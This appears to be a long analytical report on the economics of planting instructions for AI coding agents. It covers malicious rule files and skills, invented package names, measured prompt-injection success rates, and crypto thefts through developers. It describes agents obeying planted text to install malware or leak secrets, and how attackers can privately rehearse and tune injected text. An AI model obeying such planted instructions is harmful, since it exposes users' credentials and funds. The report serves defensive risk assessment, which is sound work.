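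Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, also describes a rule file used in a real attack. The company found the file, which was aimed at Codex and looked like ordinary engineering notes, in a customer's Downloads folder. The customer's agent was following it and trying to install a malicious npm package when Forever Security's software stopped it, before any code ran. The package came from a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years.

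This evidence is unusually direct because a working agent on a real machine obeyed an attacker's text, but it comes from only one machine, and the attacker stole nothing. Nobody knew how the file had arrived. The company then showed that a website could have put it there without the user clicking anything, and successfully ran the original file against Codex on an isolated machine.

Many people apparently end up running agents in their Downloads folder, though few would choose it as a workspace. About half of Forever Security's customers do so, and Claude Code alone had started more than 1,300 sessions in the folder on those customers' machines, according to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code*. Forever Security sells protection against such attacks, and its customers may not be typical.

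### Skills

Skill marketplaces have so far given attackers the best combination of low price and long life. Many malicious skills appeared in them almost as soon as they opened. Attackers posted 386 to ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, between 31 January and 2 February 2026, according to OpenSourceMalware's *ClawdBot skills ganked your crypto*. All 386 used the same server, which spread its running cost over hundreds of listings. Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analyzed from the first few weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

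The largest known case came that summer. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces it to an attacker who registered a look-alike web address on 2 July and cloned Paperclip, a popular AI tool, together with its skills. The cloned skills appeared on the marketplace skills.sh on 5 July and were harmless at first. On 11 July the attacker added setup instructions that led agents to run a program that steals passwords and keys. The skills were trending that day and again later in the month, and by 2 August their displayed install count exceeded 1.7 million. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft's GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, 22 days after they became malicious.

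The number of victims is unknown but far below 1.7 million. That figure adds up the installation counters of several skills, some of them near 300,000. If most users installed all the skills at once, the number of separate installations was closer to 300,000, and repeat installations would mean even fewer users. An agent also had to open the setup instructions before the trap could work.

The same attacker put the password stealer in two PyPI packages in July. Researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, although both continued to record downloads until 26 July. No one reported the skills for three weeks. This is only one attacker's experience, but it comes close to a controlled comparison because the kind of malware and the month were the same. A likely explanation is that PyPI's volunteers and scanners look for harmful code, while the danger in the skills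 was in written instructions.

Zenity also found dozens of other dangerous skills and hundreds of empty package names reserved for future attacks, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

### Package names that models invent

When a language model writes code, it sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register that name and wait for the model to repeat the mistake for another user. The attack doesn't require a planted instruction, though the package can contain one as easily as malicious code.

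Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, summarize their study of 16 models, which together invented 205,474 different names. About 45% of the invented names came back every time the researchers repeated the prompt, so an attacker could predict many of the mistakes. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, and 21.7% of those that open models named, according to the full study, *We Have a Package for You!*

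In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Their rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%, and DeepSeek's open model was no longer much worse than the others. All five models now have successors, so these rates don't describe the newest models.

Finding the names is cheap. Churilov spent about $1,160 on model use and found 2,282 names, or roughly 51 cents per name, and registration is free. All five models invented the same 104 names, which account for 42% of all mentions of invented names. Registries block some of these, but anyone could have registered dozens of names on an earlier version of the list.

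Few users would see any given name, since each of the 104 came up on average about 26 times in 199,840 answers, or once in 7,700. Churilov also didn't test agents that can look up package names. Such an agent should notice that a package doesn't exist and choose another, but the lookup will succeed once an attacker has registered the name. The attacker can also add a convincing README and website, as Spracklen and colleagues point out.

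Criminals have shown only modest interest. Outsiders registered 25 of Churilov's 2,282 names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the other registrations may have been innocent or defensive. Churilov had accidentally left the list of shared names online during that time, but outsiders were no more likely to register those names than the others. Such low use of a nearly free method suggests that it earns little or that criminals have easier options. The best names may also have been taken already. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the names invented by small models on users' own computers already existed on PyPI as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes.

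People make similar mistakes in documentation. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that researchers at an Israeli startup examined 8,265 files that large companies and defense contractors had published for AI systems to read. 120 of the files named packages or web addresses that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names, and the first machine contacted their server within an hour. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes a security test in which Claude took a package name that nobody owned from a document and uploaded a malicious package under it. The package reached 15 real systems in about an hour.

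### The places compared

Entries marked "measured" are counts or calculations from counts, and those marked "estimate" are rough judgments based on how each place works. Download and install counts usually overstate the reach, N.

| Place | Money and time | Reach | Lifetime before removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New package | Free, minutes to hours (estimate) | About 180 downloads each in three months (measured, *Cutting the Gordian Knot*) | Often under a day after a report (measured, PyPI), but years in one case (measured, *CHASE*) |
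| Hijacked popular package | One stolen token, price unknown; about $117,000 and 28 months for a case like xz (estimate) | Over 119,000 downloads for LiteLLM (measured, PyPI) | Usually under a day in documented thefts (measured, Santos-Grueiro); five weeks for xz (measured) |
| License or README | Nothing beyond the package (estimate) | The package's readers, plus readers of any copies (estimate) | At least as long as the package (estimate) |
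| Public bug report | Free, minutes (estimate) | A handful of sessions (estimate) | Days to months (estimate) |
| Shared rule file | Free to post, hours to prepare (estimate) | One known machine (measured, Forever Security); wider reach unknown | Weeks or more, since downloaded copies remain (estimate) |
| Skill marketplace | A web address and several weeks of part-time work (estimate) | 1.7 million displayed installs (measured, Zenity Labs); perhaps 300,000 separate ones (estimate) | 22 days (measured, Zenity Labs) |
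| Invented package name | About $1,160 to search five models (measured, Churilov); registration free | One mention in 7,700 answers for a widely shared name (measured, Churilov) | Same as a new package (estimate) |

Money is a minor obstacle in every case except xz, the extreme one. An audience is harder to get, and attackers steal one, imitate a project that already has one, or wait for one. The skills attacker imitated a popular tool and was trending nine days after registering the web address. If that month of work was worth $5,000, the fixed cost in the invented campaign is about right for this kind of attack, and nearly all of it is labor.

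Planted instructions can also reach more agents as agents install more software. Adebayo reports data from Bloom, which sells security software, showing that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on some developers' machines. Most of these packages are legitimate, but each one gives a stranger's text another chance to reach an agent.

### Testing the text before release

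Someone who plants text for a coding agent can rent the same model that the victim uses, try the text hundreds of times in private, and publish only a version that works. The victim's model retains nothing from those trials. A criminal who writes a phishing email can't test it on the recipient first, and a failed attempt may put that person on guard.

Malware writers can already test their programs against antivirus products before release. With planted text, attackers can also test persuasion in advance, whereas they used to have to guess how a human reader would respond.

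Testing mainly protects the attacker against a bad investment. The invented campaign breaks even when agents obey the planted instructions in 0.5% of sessions. At that rate, there is only about a 5% chance that 600 trials would all fail, so 600 failures would be a good reason to give up. At an assumed 50 cents per trial, the test costs $300. If agents obey in only 0.1% of sessions, the attacker loses $4,000 on average and could have avoided most of that loss by testing first.

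The attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim uses. Wang and colleagues tuned their text on their own stand-in agent, without access to the agents they later attacked. In tests across 8 agent frameworks and 13 models, the text still worked when the victim's agent used different software and a different model. An attacker could therefore pay for one round of testing and use the result against customers of several AI companies. Testing privately also gives those companies no warning, because it avoids the records that trials on their hosted models would leave.

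Rehearsals will often overstate how well an instruction works. Suppose an attacker tests 100 wordings 100 times each, and every wording has a true success rate of 1%. The best one will probably appear to work at least 4% of the time by luck alone. Retesting it corrects that error, but the victim's setup may still have different rules, permissions and tasks that change what the agent does.

A successful test can also go out of date if the model changes before a package has reached its readers. The attacker then has to test again, which turns part of the fixed cost into a running cost. This matters least for a hijacked package, which reaches all of them within hours, and most for a new package or cloned skill that needs weeks to become popular.

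## How often agents obey planted instructions

Published success rates for planted instructions range from 0% to more than 90%. Both extremes come from tests of models released in 2026, so model age can't fully explain the range. The rate also depends on where the planted text appears, what the user asked for, how much work went into the attack, and what the researchers counted as success.

### The high rates of 2025

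Some of the highest figures come from *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which tested agents with a system called AIShellJack. The researchers wrote 314 planted instructions, each describing an action that real intruders take on a computer, and put them in rule files. They then asked Cursor or GitHub Copilot to reorganize a project according to those rules, and let the agents run commands without approval. Over 2,826 runs, the success rate ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 84.1% for Cursor in its automatic mode. The software around the model also affected the rate. On the same project with the same model, Claude 4 Sonnet, Cursor obeyed 69.1% of the instructions and Copilot 52.2%.

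The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that matched even part of the intended one. This criterion could overcount successes, but in a sample they checked by hand, the agent had carried out the whole action in 89.6% of the successes. Agents obeyed instructions to send data out less often, 55.6% of the time, although only nine of the 314 instructions were of that kind.

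Wording mattered a great deal. In a smaller test with 20 of the instructions, two changes to how the text presented its request cut the successes to one or none, while two others left them at 17 and 19. An average over many wordings is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve after discarding the ineffective ones.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because Liu and colleagues ran the tests around May 2025, on models that have since had several successors. The tests also planted the instructions in rule files, where an agent has the most reason to obey them.

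### Text in trusted places

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that automatically review proposed changes on GitHub, without a person approving each run. Such agents are common. A GitHub search in September 2026 found references to Anthropic's version alone in about 30,300 configuration files. The researchers set up temporary repositories, submitted changes as an outsider would, and checked what the agents did. They tried 11 attacks, five times each, on agents from four providers, and each provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

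Nine models faced the same set of attacks. The planted text worked in 4 of 30 combinations of model and attack when it was in a bug report or the description of a change, and in 14 of 18 when it was in a rule file that the outsider had added to the proposed change. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in the set. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, obeyed all four that applied to it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was fairly new, resisted the text in descriptions but obeyed both rule files.

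Rule files worked so well because the harness loaded the outsider's file as if the project's owner had written it. Training a model to distrust outsiders' comments doesn't help if the harness presents an outsider's text as the owner's. AI companies can therefore lower p by changing the harness as well as by training the model.

The researchers ran each attack only five times, and they calculated that an attack that failed every time might still succeed up to 43% of the time. But live tests do catch successful attacks that simulations miss. Of 14 attacks that worked on GitHub, one well-known simulated benchmark wrongly predicted that 10 would fail, and two others missed all 14, because the simulations left out details such as where GitHub stores its keys.

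### The user's own request

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks fixed and varied what the user asked for. They gave Codex, running GPT-5.4 with full permissions, four kinds of task in 20 real projects, for 1,920 runs in total. They counted an attack as successful only if a secret they had placed on the machine reached a fake server. Attacks succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests, 24.9% for installing and building the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug.

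Liu and colleagues had found that the user's request made little difference, with at least 15 of 20 attacks working for every task. The two results are compatible because an agent consults a rule file for almost any task, whereas Zhu and colleagues put their traps in setup and test files, which matter only for some tasks.

Those traps were also malicious code rather than English instructions, so the 45.5% isn't the obedience rate in the profit equation. The study's breakdown by whether the agent had read the file implies that the theft succeeded in about 27% of the test runs in which the agent never opened it. A planted instruction could not have worked in those runs, because an agent has to read an instruction to obey it.

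The study is more useful as evidence about warnings, which agents gave in 8.2% of runs when asked to run tests and 30.9% when asked to install the project. Adding security rules produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce thefts, often because the agent warned the user after the code had run. The pattern across tasks also appeared with GPT-5.5 and two other agents, of which Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant.

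### What developers publish about current models

The largest recent tests appear in system cards, the test reports that developers publish with their models. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a benchmark run by Gray Swan, a security company that holds public competitions in attacking AI agents. Gray Swan kept 1,804 attacks that worked on several models and tried them in 37 scenarios. A single attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. An attacker allowed 15 attempts at the same scenario succeeded 1.0% of the time overall and 0.3% of the time in coding scenarios.

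Other companies' models did worse. Attacks on the best of them, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, and the rate for most was between 24% and 53%. In an earlier round, which Anthropic published in July, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on a single attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15. Anthropic benefits from such comparisons, though Gray Swan ran the tests. Rivals publish less comparable data, and VentureBeat noted in early 2026 that OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figures. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

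A fixed set of attacks also goes stale. Claude Opus 5 fell to 0.2% of single attempts in July and 0.4% in September, after Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios. (The September round also counted cases in which an older model answered in place of Opus 5, which may explain part of the rise.)

Attacks succeed far more often when the attacker adapts. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, practices on earlier Claude models using the same 40 coding scenarios as the test, then makes 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and in 2.05% when Anthropic's probes inspected text from files and tools before the model acted on it. A stronger version of Shade, with longer training and more varied attacks, succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 56.87% of attempts without the probes and 12.80% with them. Against Opus 5, the rates were 90.93% without the probes and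 18.21% with them.

Nearly all of Fable 5.1's failures in these coding tests came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's classifiers can redirect requests that look like hacking to Opus 4.8, which is more likely to obey planted instructions. In the harder test, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests and accounted for every successful attack. Fable 5.1 handled the other 2,826 without a failure, although these may have been weaker attacks, since the classifiers had not redirected them. Opus 5's failure rate against the original Shade also rose, from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, when Anthropic began to include the older model's answers. The higher figure is more relevant to customers because they use the whole product.

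Anthropic argues that these tests are harsher than real attacks, because a real attacker doesn't know the victim's setup and risks detection with every attempt. The point about setup is sound, but the one about detection is weaker because attackers can rehearse privately without alerting anyone. Still, few criminals are likely to have a tool as good as Shade.

| Test | Agents and models | Trials | What counted as success | Result |
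|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Cursor and Copilot, with models from early 2025 | 2,826 | Running at least part of the intended command | 41.1% to 84.1% |
| Isbarov and colleagues | Automatic reviewers on GitHub, nine models | Five per attack | A stolen key or a missed security flaw | 4 of 30 attacks through descriptions, 14 of 18 through rule files |
| Zhu and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 1,920 | A secret reaching a fake server | 8.6% to 45.5%, by task (malicious code) |
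| Anthropic, fixed attacks | Fable 5.1, no probes | 7,124 | Following the planted instruction | 0.1% |
| Anthropic, original Shade | Fable 5.1 with probes | 8,000 | Following the planted instruction | 2.05% |
| Anthropic, stronger Shade | Fable 5.1 with probes | 8,000 | Following the planted instruction | 12.80% |

No person approved the agents' commands in any of these tests, so the tests don't measure how much approval helps. Software now does much of the approving in Claude Code. Claude Code's default mode combines the probes with a classifier that can block a dangerous command before it runs. In Anthropic's tests of browser agents, that combination reduced Fable 5.1's failures from 2.64% of attempts to none in 110 scenarios. The coding tests used only the probes, so Claude Code's default mode probably protects users better than the last two rows suggest.

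### Repeated tries

Even a low obedience rate can give an attacker a good chance of at least one success. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent obeys a planted instruction 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The attacker would need about 300 tries to raise that chance to 95%.

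Measured success rates are lower than the formula predicts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack worked on Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts success 38% of the time within 10 tries and 99% within 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the formula predicts 38% within 15 tries, but Gray Swan measured 20.0%.

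The shortfall arises because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The original Shade succeeded in 2.05% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 with probes. If every attempt had had that chance of success, 200 attempts on each of the 40 scenarios would have broken about 39 of them, but Shade broke only 18. An attacker who has failed many times on one scenario will probably fail on the next attempt too, and would do better to try a different scenario.

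### Many copies of one model

When an attacker plants text, each attempt is usually a different person's agent reading the same words. Many of those agents run the same model, so if the text works or fails on one, it will probably do the same on others doing similar work.

Isbarov and colleagues' tests give direct evidence that copies of an agent tend to respond alike to the same attack. On GitHub, they ran each of 23 combinations of workflow and attack type five times, and all five runs ended the same way every time. About 65% of the combinations succeeded. If each run had independently had a 65% chance of success, five runs would have agreed only about 12% of the time, and agreement across all 23 combinations would have been practically impossible. However, the copies were working on identical projects, while real victims' agents work on different ones. Copies also don't always agree. When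 the researchers repeated two of the attacks on Hugging Face, another site for sharing code and models, one text worked in one run out of five.

This correlation doesn't change the attacker's average profit, but it makes the outcome much less certain. The table uses the invented campaign again, with 10,000 readers, an average obedience rate of 1%, and a fixed cost of $5,000. It compares independent sessions with two cases in which a text has a 1% chance of working on every copy of a model and otherwise works on none.

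| | Independent sessions | Ten equally popular models | One model used by everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents that obey | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average profit | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Chance of losing money | 12% | 90% | 99% |
| Profit if the text works on one model | Not applicable | $95,000 | $995,000 |

Real cases lie between the first column and the others. The more developers rely on a few models, the more a campaign's return depends on a small chance of a large payoff.

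Correlated failure mostly hurts attackers who don't test their planted instructions privately first. If a text works on either all copies of a model or none, an attacker can find out which with one test on a rented copy and discard the texts that fail, paying only for the tests. Agents will then obey the texts that reach victims much more often than they would obey the average text. If every session instead had an independent 1% chance of obeying, the attacker could learn that rate by testing but couldn't improve it.

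### A plausible range for p

A reasonable estimate is that a current frontier agent with its normal protections obeys planted instructions in 0.1% to 3% of the sessions that read them, provided the attacker hasn't tuned the text extensively. The low end comes from Fable 5.1 and the high end from GPT-5.6 Sol. The invented campaign's break-even rate of 0.5% is within that range. An attacker with a tool like the stronger Shade might reach 13% to 18%, judging by the results for Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with probes.

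The low end of the range is fairly reliable for attacks like those in the benchmark, because it comes from more than 7,000 runs by an outside company, but it covers only one developer's model. The high end is less reliable because it comes from one OpenAI model in the July round. Both models have since been replaced. Anthropic announced Fable 5.1's replacement in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Newer models will probably resist old attacks better, but attackers also improve. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test, according to VentureBeat. By July, Shade succeeded in 7% of its attempts on the newer Opus 4.8, and in 17% when the model answered without reasoning first.

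As a rough guess, a small, cheap agent obeys planted instructions 4% to 20% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna, a less capable relative of Sol, obeyed within 15 attempts in 43.9% of cases, which implies a rate of at least 3.8% per attempt. The top of the range comes from a replay of real attacks in which one small model obeyed 19% of the time. An old model such as GPT-4o-mini may obey much more often, particularly when the planted text is in a rule file.

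This second range is much less certain than the first, and a model's price doesn't reliably predict where it falls. The stronger Shade succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 19.47% of attempts without probes, about a third of its success rate against Fable 5.1, which costs more. Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, was the most resistant model outside Anthropic in September. A company would learn more about its own risk from testing its agent with the agent's usual permissions and files than from looking up the model's size.

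## What a break-in at a software team is worth

To profit after an agent obeys a planted instruction, the attacker still has to find something valuable that the agent can reach, take it before anyone intervenes, and turn it into money that nobody can recover. Those steps determine the conversion rate, q, and the payoff, V.

Figures exist for very few attacks that plant text for a coding agent to obey, so the best evidence comes from older ways of breaking in through developers. A stolen key is worth the same whether an agent or a person leaks it. As far as the published accounts show, the thefts described here involved malicious code, stolen credentials and fake job interviews, not planted text.

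### Two billion downloads for a few hundred dollars

In 2018 a stranger offered to take over event-stream, a JavaScript package with roughly two million downloads a week, and its unpaid maintainer, who no longer used it, agreed. The stranger added a dependency called flatmap-stream and, early in October, released a version of flatmap-stream containing hidden malicious code. The code activated only inside Copay, a bitcoin wallet made by BitPay, so nearly everyone who installed it was in no danger. Inside Copay, it copied the keys to accounts holding at least 100 bitcoin, then worth more than $600,000, or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash, a related currency.

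The attacker gave up almost all of the package's reach to target a few very rich victims. Because the code did nothing on most computers, most developers had no reason to notice it, and it survived for about seven weeks, until developers traced an odd warning message to it. The total losses never became public, so the attack may have earned anything from nothing to a fortune.

In September 2025, attackers hijacked chalk, debug and at least 16 other npm packages to steal cryptocurrency from visitors to any website built with them. Krebs on Security (2025) put the packages' combined downloads at more than two billion a week. The attackers tricked the maintainer with a fake npm website they had registered only two days earlier. When a visitor made a cryptocurrency payment, the attackers' code, running in the visitor's browser, replaced the recipient's address with one of their own.

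To lose money, a person had to visit a website that had rebuilt its pages with a bad version during the roughly two hours before the maintainer and npm began removing the bad versions. The visitor then had to send cryptocurrency from a browser wallet and miss the changed address. Each of these steps cut the number of possible victims. Security Alliance, a nonprofit group of cryptocurrency-security researchers, first put the takings at under $50, made up of about five cents' worth of ether and $20 of an obscure token. The security company Socket soon counted about $600. The two figures are compatible because Security Alliance had mainly tracked a single Ethereum address, while Socket covered several currencies.

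The packages are usually downloaded about 24 million times in two hours. If one in ten of those downloads fetched a bad version, the attackers earned a fortieth of a cent per bad download, and that money came from only a handful of payments.

The same packages also ran on developers' computers and company servers, where they could have collected passwords and keys. A security consultant quoted by Krebs on Security found it remarkable that the attackers had tried nothing more ambitious. Two weeks earlier, other attackers had hijacked nx, a development toolkit with as many as six million weekly downloads, and searched its users' machines for credentials. But they posted what they found in public GitHub repositories under the victims' accounts, where any rival could take it too.

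### A browser extension and a supplier's laptop

Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in September 2025, used each victim's publishing token to infect that victim's other packages. Its second wave began on 24 November and left stolen secrets in more than 25,000 public GitHub repositories. The security company Wiz counted about 400,000 possible secrets, but an automated checker had confirmed only about 10,000 as working.

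Trust Wallet, which makes a browser extension for holding cryptocurrency, concluded that the worm had probably exposed its developers' GitHub secrets, which gave an attacker the extension's source code and a key for publishing it in Google's Chrome Web Store. On 24 December the attacker used the key to release a version that copied users' recovery phrases, the lists of words that give control of a wallet. Asianet Newsable's *Binance's CZ Says Trust Wallet Will Refund $7M After Security Hack* (2025) reports the first estimate of the losses, about $7 million, and an early suspicion that an insider was responsible. Trust Wallet later raised the total to about $8.5 million from some 2,520 wallets, or about $3,400 each.

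The extension had about a million users, far fewer than chalk or debug, but every user had a reason to keep money in it. The attacker also didn't need to wait for users to make a payment, because a recovery phrase is enough to empty a wallet. The theft through one publishing key therefore brought in about 14,000 times as much as the hijack of 18 packages with two billion weekly downloads.

The theft also came a month after the worm. Registries can remove an infected package within hours, but a key it has already copied keeps working until its owner replaces it. A fast takedown therefore limits reach, N, much more than it limits q.

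Trust Wallet is an exception among the worm's victims. The $8.5 million stolen from it averages $850 per secret across the 10,000 working secrets, or about $21 across all 400,000 possible ones. Without Trust Wallet, the known takings per secret would be close to zero, although thieves may have used other secrets without anyone tracing the losses to the worm.

The February 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit shows how much more a credential can be worth. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes it to a North Korean group the bureau calls TraderTraitor. The group got in through a supplier, Safe{Wallet}, whose web software lets several people jointly approve a transfer. Early that month, the group took over a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer, stole temporary login tokens for the supplier's cloud account, and altered the web application's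 code. Elastic's *Bit ByBit*, which recreates the attack for training, notes that outsiders still don't know whether the attackers rebuilt the whole application or changed a single file.

On 21 February, Bybit's staff approved what their screens showed as a routine transfer, and the transaction gave the attackers control of the wallet. Many other organizations used the same web application, but the attackers wrote the altered code to act only on Bybit's wallet. The event-stream attackers had also ignored most of the people they could reach.

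### Bitget, Binance and North Korea's takings

Bitget, one of two larger exchanges that lost money in the autumn of 2026, lost $387 million in September. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* attributes the theft to North Korea and classes it as an infrastructure compromise, meaning that the attackers got control of keys or internal systems. The classification does not show how they first got in or whether an AI agent helped them.

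Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.4 billion on 29 October and published its own account five days later. According to *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026), the attackers first reached one of its wallet engineers in June, when the engineer clicked a malicious search ad and downloaded a doctored copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer and colleagues worked on.

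In September they approached another engineer through a job-hunting site, posing as the project director of a company that didn't exist. After several interviews they gave him a coding assignment. He downloaded it to his work computer, and malicious code in it ran during setup. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two colleagues who worked on wallets. One of those machines held a token for deploying software. On 29 October they used the token to run a script against the service that signs Binance's transfers, and within minutes money was leaving the exchange's hot wallets, which are connected to the internet.

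The attackers got into the company through a fake download and a fake job. Binance also lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among their techniques, but its account doesn't identify the tool as a coding agent or describe any planted text that misled it. The attackers may simply have used the tool's access to other machines, as they might have used any internal system with the same permissions.

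The FBI and private analysts blame TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies responsibility, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). If the FBI and the analysts are right, this theft accounts for much of the cryptocurrency North Korea has stolen. TRM Labs attributes about $12.8 billion in cryptocurrency thefts to North Korea since 2017, across 100 incidents, including $7.4 billion in the first ten months of 2026. North Korea's share of the value stolen worldwide was 85% in those ten months, up from 7% in 2020.

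Without Binance, the 2026 total would be about $1 billion, which is fairly low compared with the roughly $1.3 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025 that Chainalysis's annual crime reports attribute to North Korea. Chainalysis and TRM Labs attribute thefts differently, so small differences between their totals mean little. But the skew is clear from TRM Labs' figures alone, in which five thefts, including Bybit, Bitget and Binance, account for $9.1 billion and the other 95 average about $39 million.

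These groups also have good alternatives to attacking software. The FBI blames North Korea for a scheme called FaceStealer, which used hijacked messaging accounts and deepfake videos to steal $400 million over 18 months, or about $22 million a month.

### Why cryptocurrency is quicker to steal

Anyone who holds the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet can move its contents at any hour. The transfer is final within seconds or minutes, whereas banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. The key is a string of text, and developers sometimes keep it in the same configuration files as their other secrets. An agent or a malicious package that can copy a cloud password can usually copy a wallet key as well.

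At a company that handles cryptocurrency, an attacker who can change the software may be able to redirect funds without a private key, because the software controls where wallets send money or displays the transactions that employees approve. This happened at Bybit and, in a different form, at Binance. At most other companies, an attacker with the same access would still have to sell something or extort someone to make money.

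The transfers are public, however, and an exchange may refuse to buy coins that analysts have linked to a theft, so a thief has to launder them first. *Binance hack* (Reiner, 2026) reports that after the Binance theft, the thieves swapped other currencies for bitcoin through Thorchain, a service that trades between blockchains without a company in the middle. They then sent the bitcoin into coinjoins, transactions that combine many people's coins so that outsiders can't easily trace whose coins went where. One coordinator handled nearly all of that mixing and, according to the analytics company Elliptic, refuses to block stolen funds.

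A thief can probably launder $8 million more easily than $6 billion. In the days after the Trust Wallet theft, the security company PeckShield traced more than $4 million, about half of the money, to exchanges and swap services. Billions of dollars can't pass through such services in a few days without moving prices and attracting attention.

### What the Binance thieves kept

Much of the money stolen from Binance was in stablecoins, tokens that stay close to a dollar in value because a company promises to redeem them. That company can block any address from sending or receiving its tokens. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that can do this. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) describes the first hour after the theft as a race by the attackers to exchange their stablecoins before the issuers acted.

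The thieves moved $500 million of stablecoins into a wallet set up for swapping. In nearly 20 minutes they exchanged $325 million for ether worth $285 million, a loss of about 12%. They would have lost less by selling more slowly, but they had no time, and trading larger sums at once would probably have cost them even more. The freezes began about an hour after the first withdrawals.

Tether and Circle did most of the freezing. Tether blocked more than $1.5 billion of its tokens in 30 minutes and Circle blocked $1.1 billion, according to Weeks and Kharif (2026), in *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto*. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the stolen funds, had been frozen or intercepted.

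That left the thieves with at most $3.5 billion. Reiner reports Elliptic's figures for 20 November, which put $2.35 billion in wallets that analysts still link to the theft. At least another $247 million had gone through coinjoins, so only about 4% of the stolen money had become hard to trace. Reiner also mentions a further $149 million, but CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026) gives that as the total mixed from 1 to 20 November, so it is probably an earlier reading of the same running total. If so, the thieves mixed nearly $100 million in about three days, and at that pace they would need about ten more weeks to mix the $2.35 billion.

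The remaining $900 million or so is harder to account for. Hurried swaps, transfers that the analysts don't count and falling prices may explain much of it. On 17 November, for example, the thieves moved about 488,000 ether, worth $860 million. A few days later, the price was about $1,600, and the same ether was worth roughly $80 million less.

A reasonable estimate of the thieves' gain is therefore $2.6 billion at most, about 40% of the headline figure, before whatever they pay brokers to turn bitcoin into ordinary money. That is still far more than the work would have cost. If 20 people spent five months on the theft at $100,000 a year each, they would have cost about $830,000. Binance also stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, and even if each of those had cost as much, the total of $48 million would be less than 2% of the gain. But that total covers only Binance, where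 an attack succeeded, and the same groups have presumably also spent money on exchanges they never broke into.

Thieves lose frozen money whether or not the victim gets it back, and the victim may wait a long time. By 12 November, the US Justice Department had court authority to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of this money, according to the Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). Usually, a forfeiture claim follows, and a judge decides who has a right to the money. Binance had not confirmed by 22 November how much it had received, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). It has promised to cover its customers' losses in full.

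The 45% would be a poor guide to other thefts. Bybit lost mainly ether, and two months later its chief executive reported that only 3.8% of the money was frozen and about 28% had become untraceable. After thieves took $100 million from the blockchain company Harmony in 2022, two exchanges froze $1.4 million of it, according to The Record's *Binance, Huobi freeze some cryptocurrency stolen in $100 million Harmony hack*. The Binance freezes were also unusually fast. Weeks and Kharif note that Circle had until recently waited for a court order before acting. This time, both issuers had requests from Binance and the US government. A small company that loses $2 million can't count on the same attention.

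| Theft | Access gained | How it became money | How long it lasted | Amount stolen | What the attackers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | Control of a package and its dependency | Copying the keys of rich Copay wallets | About seven weeks | No public total | Unknown |
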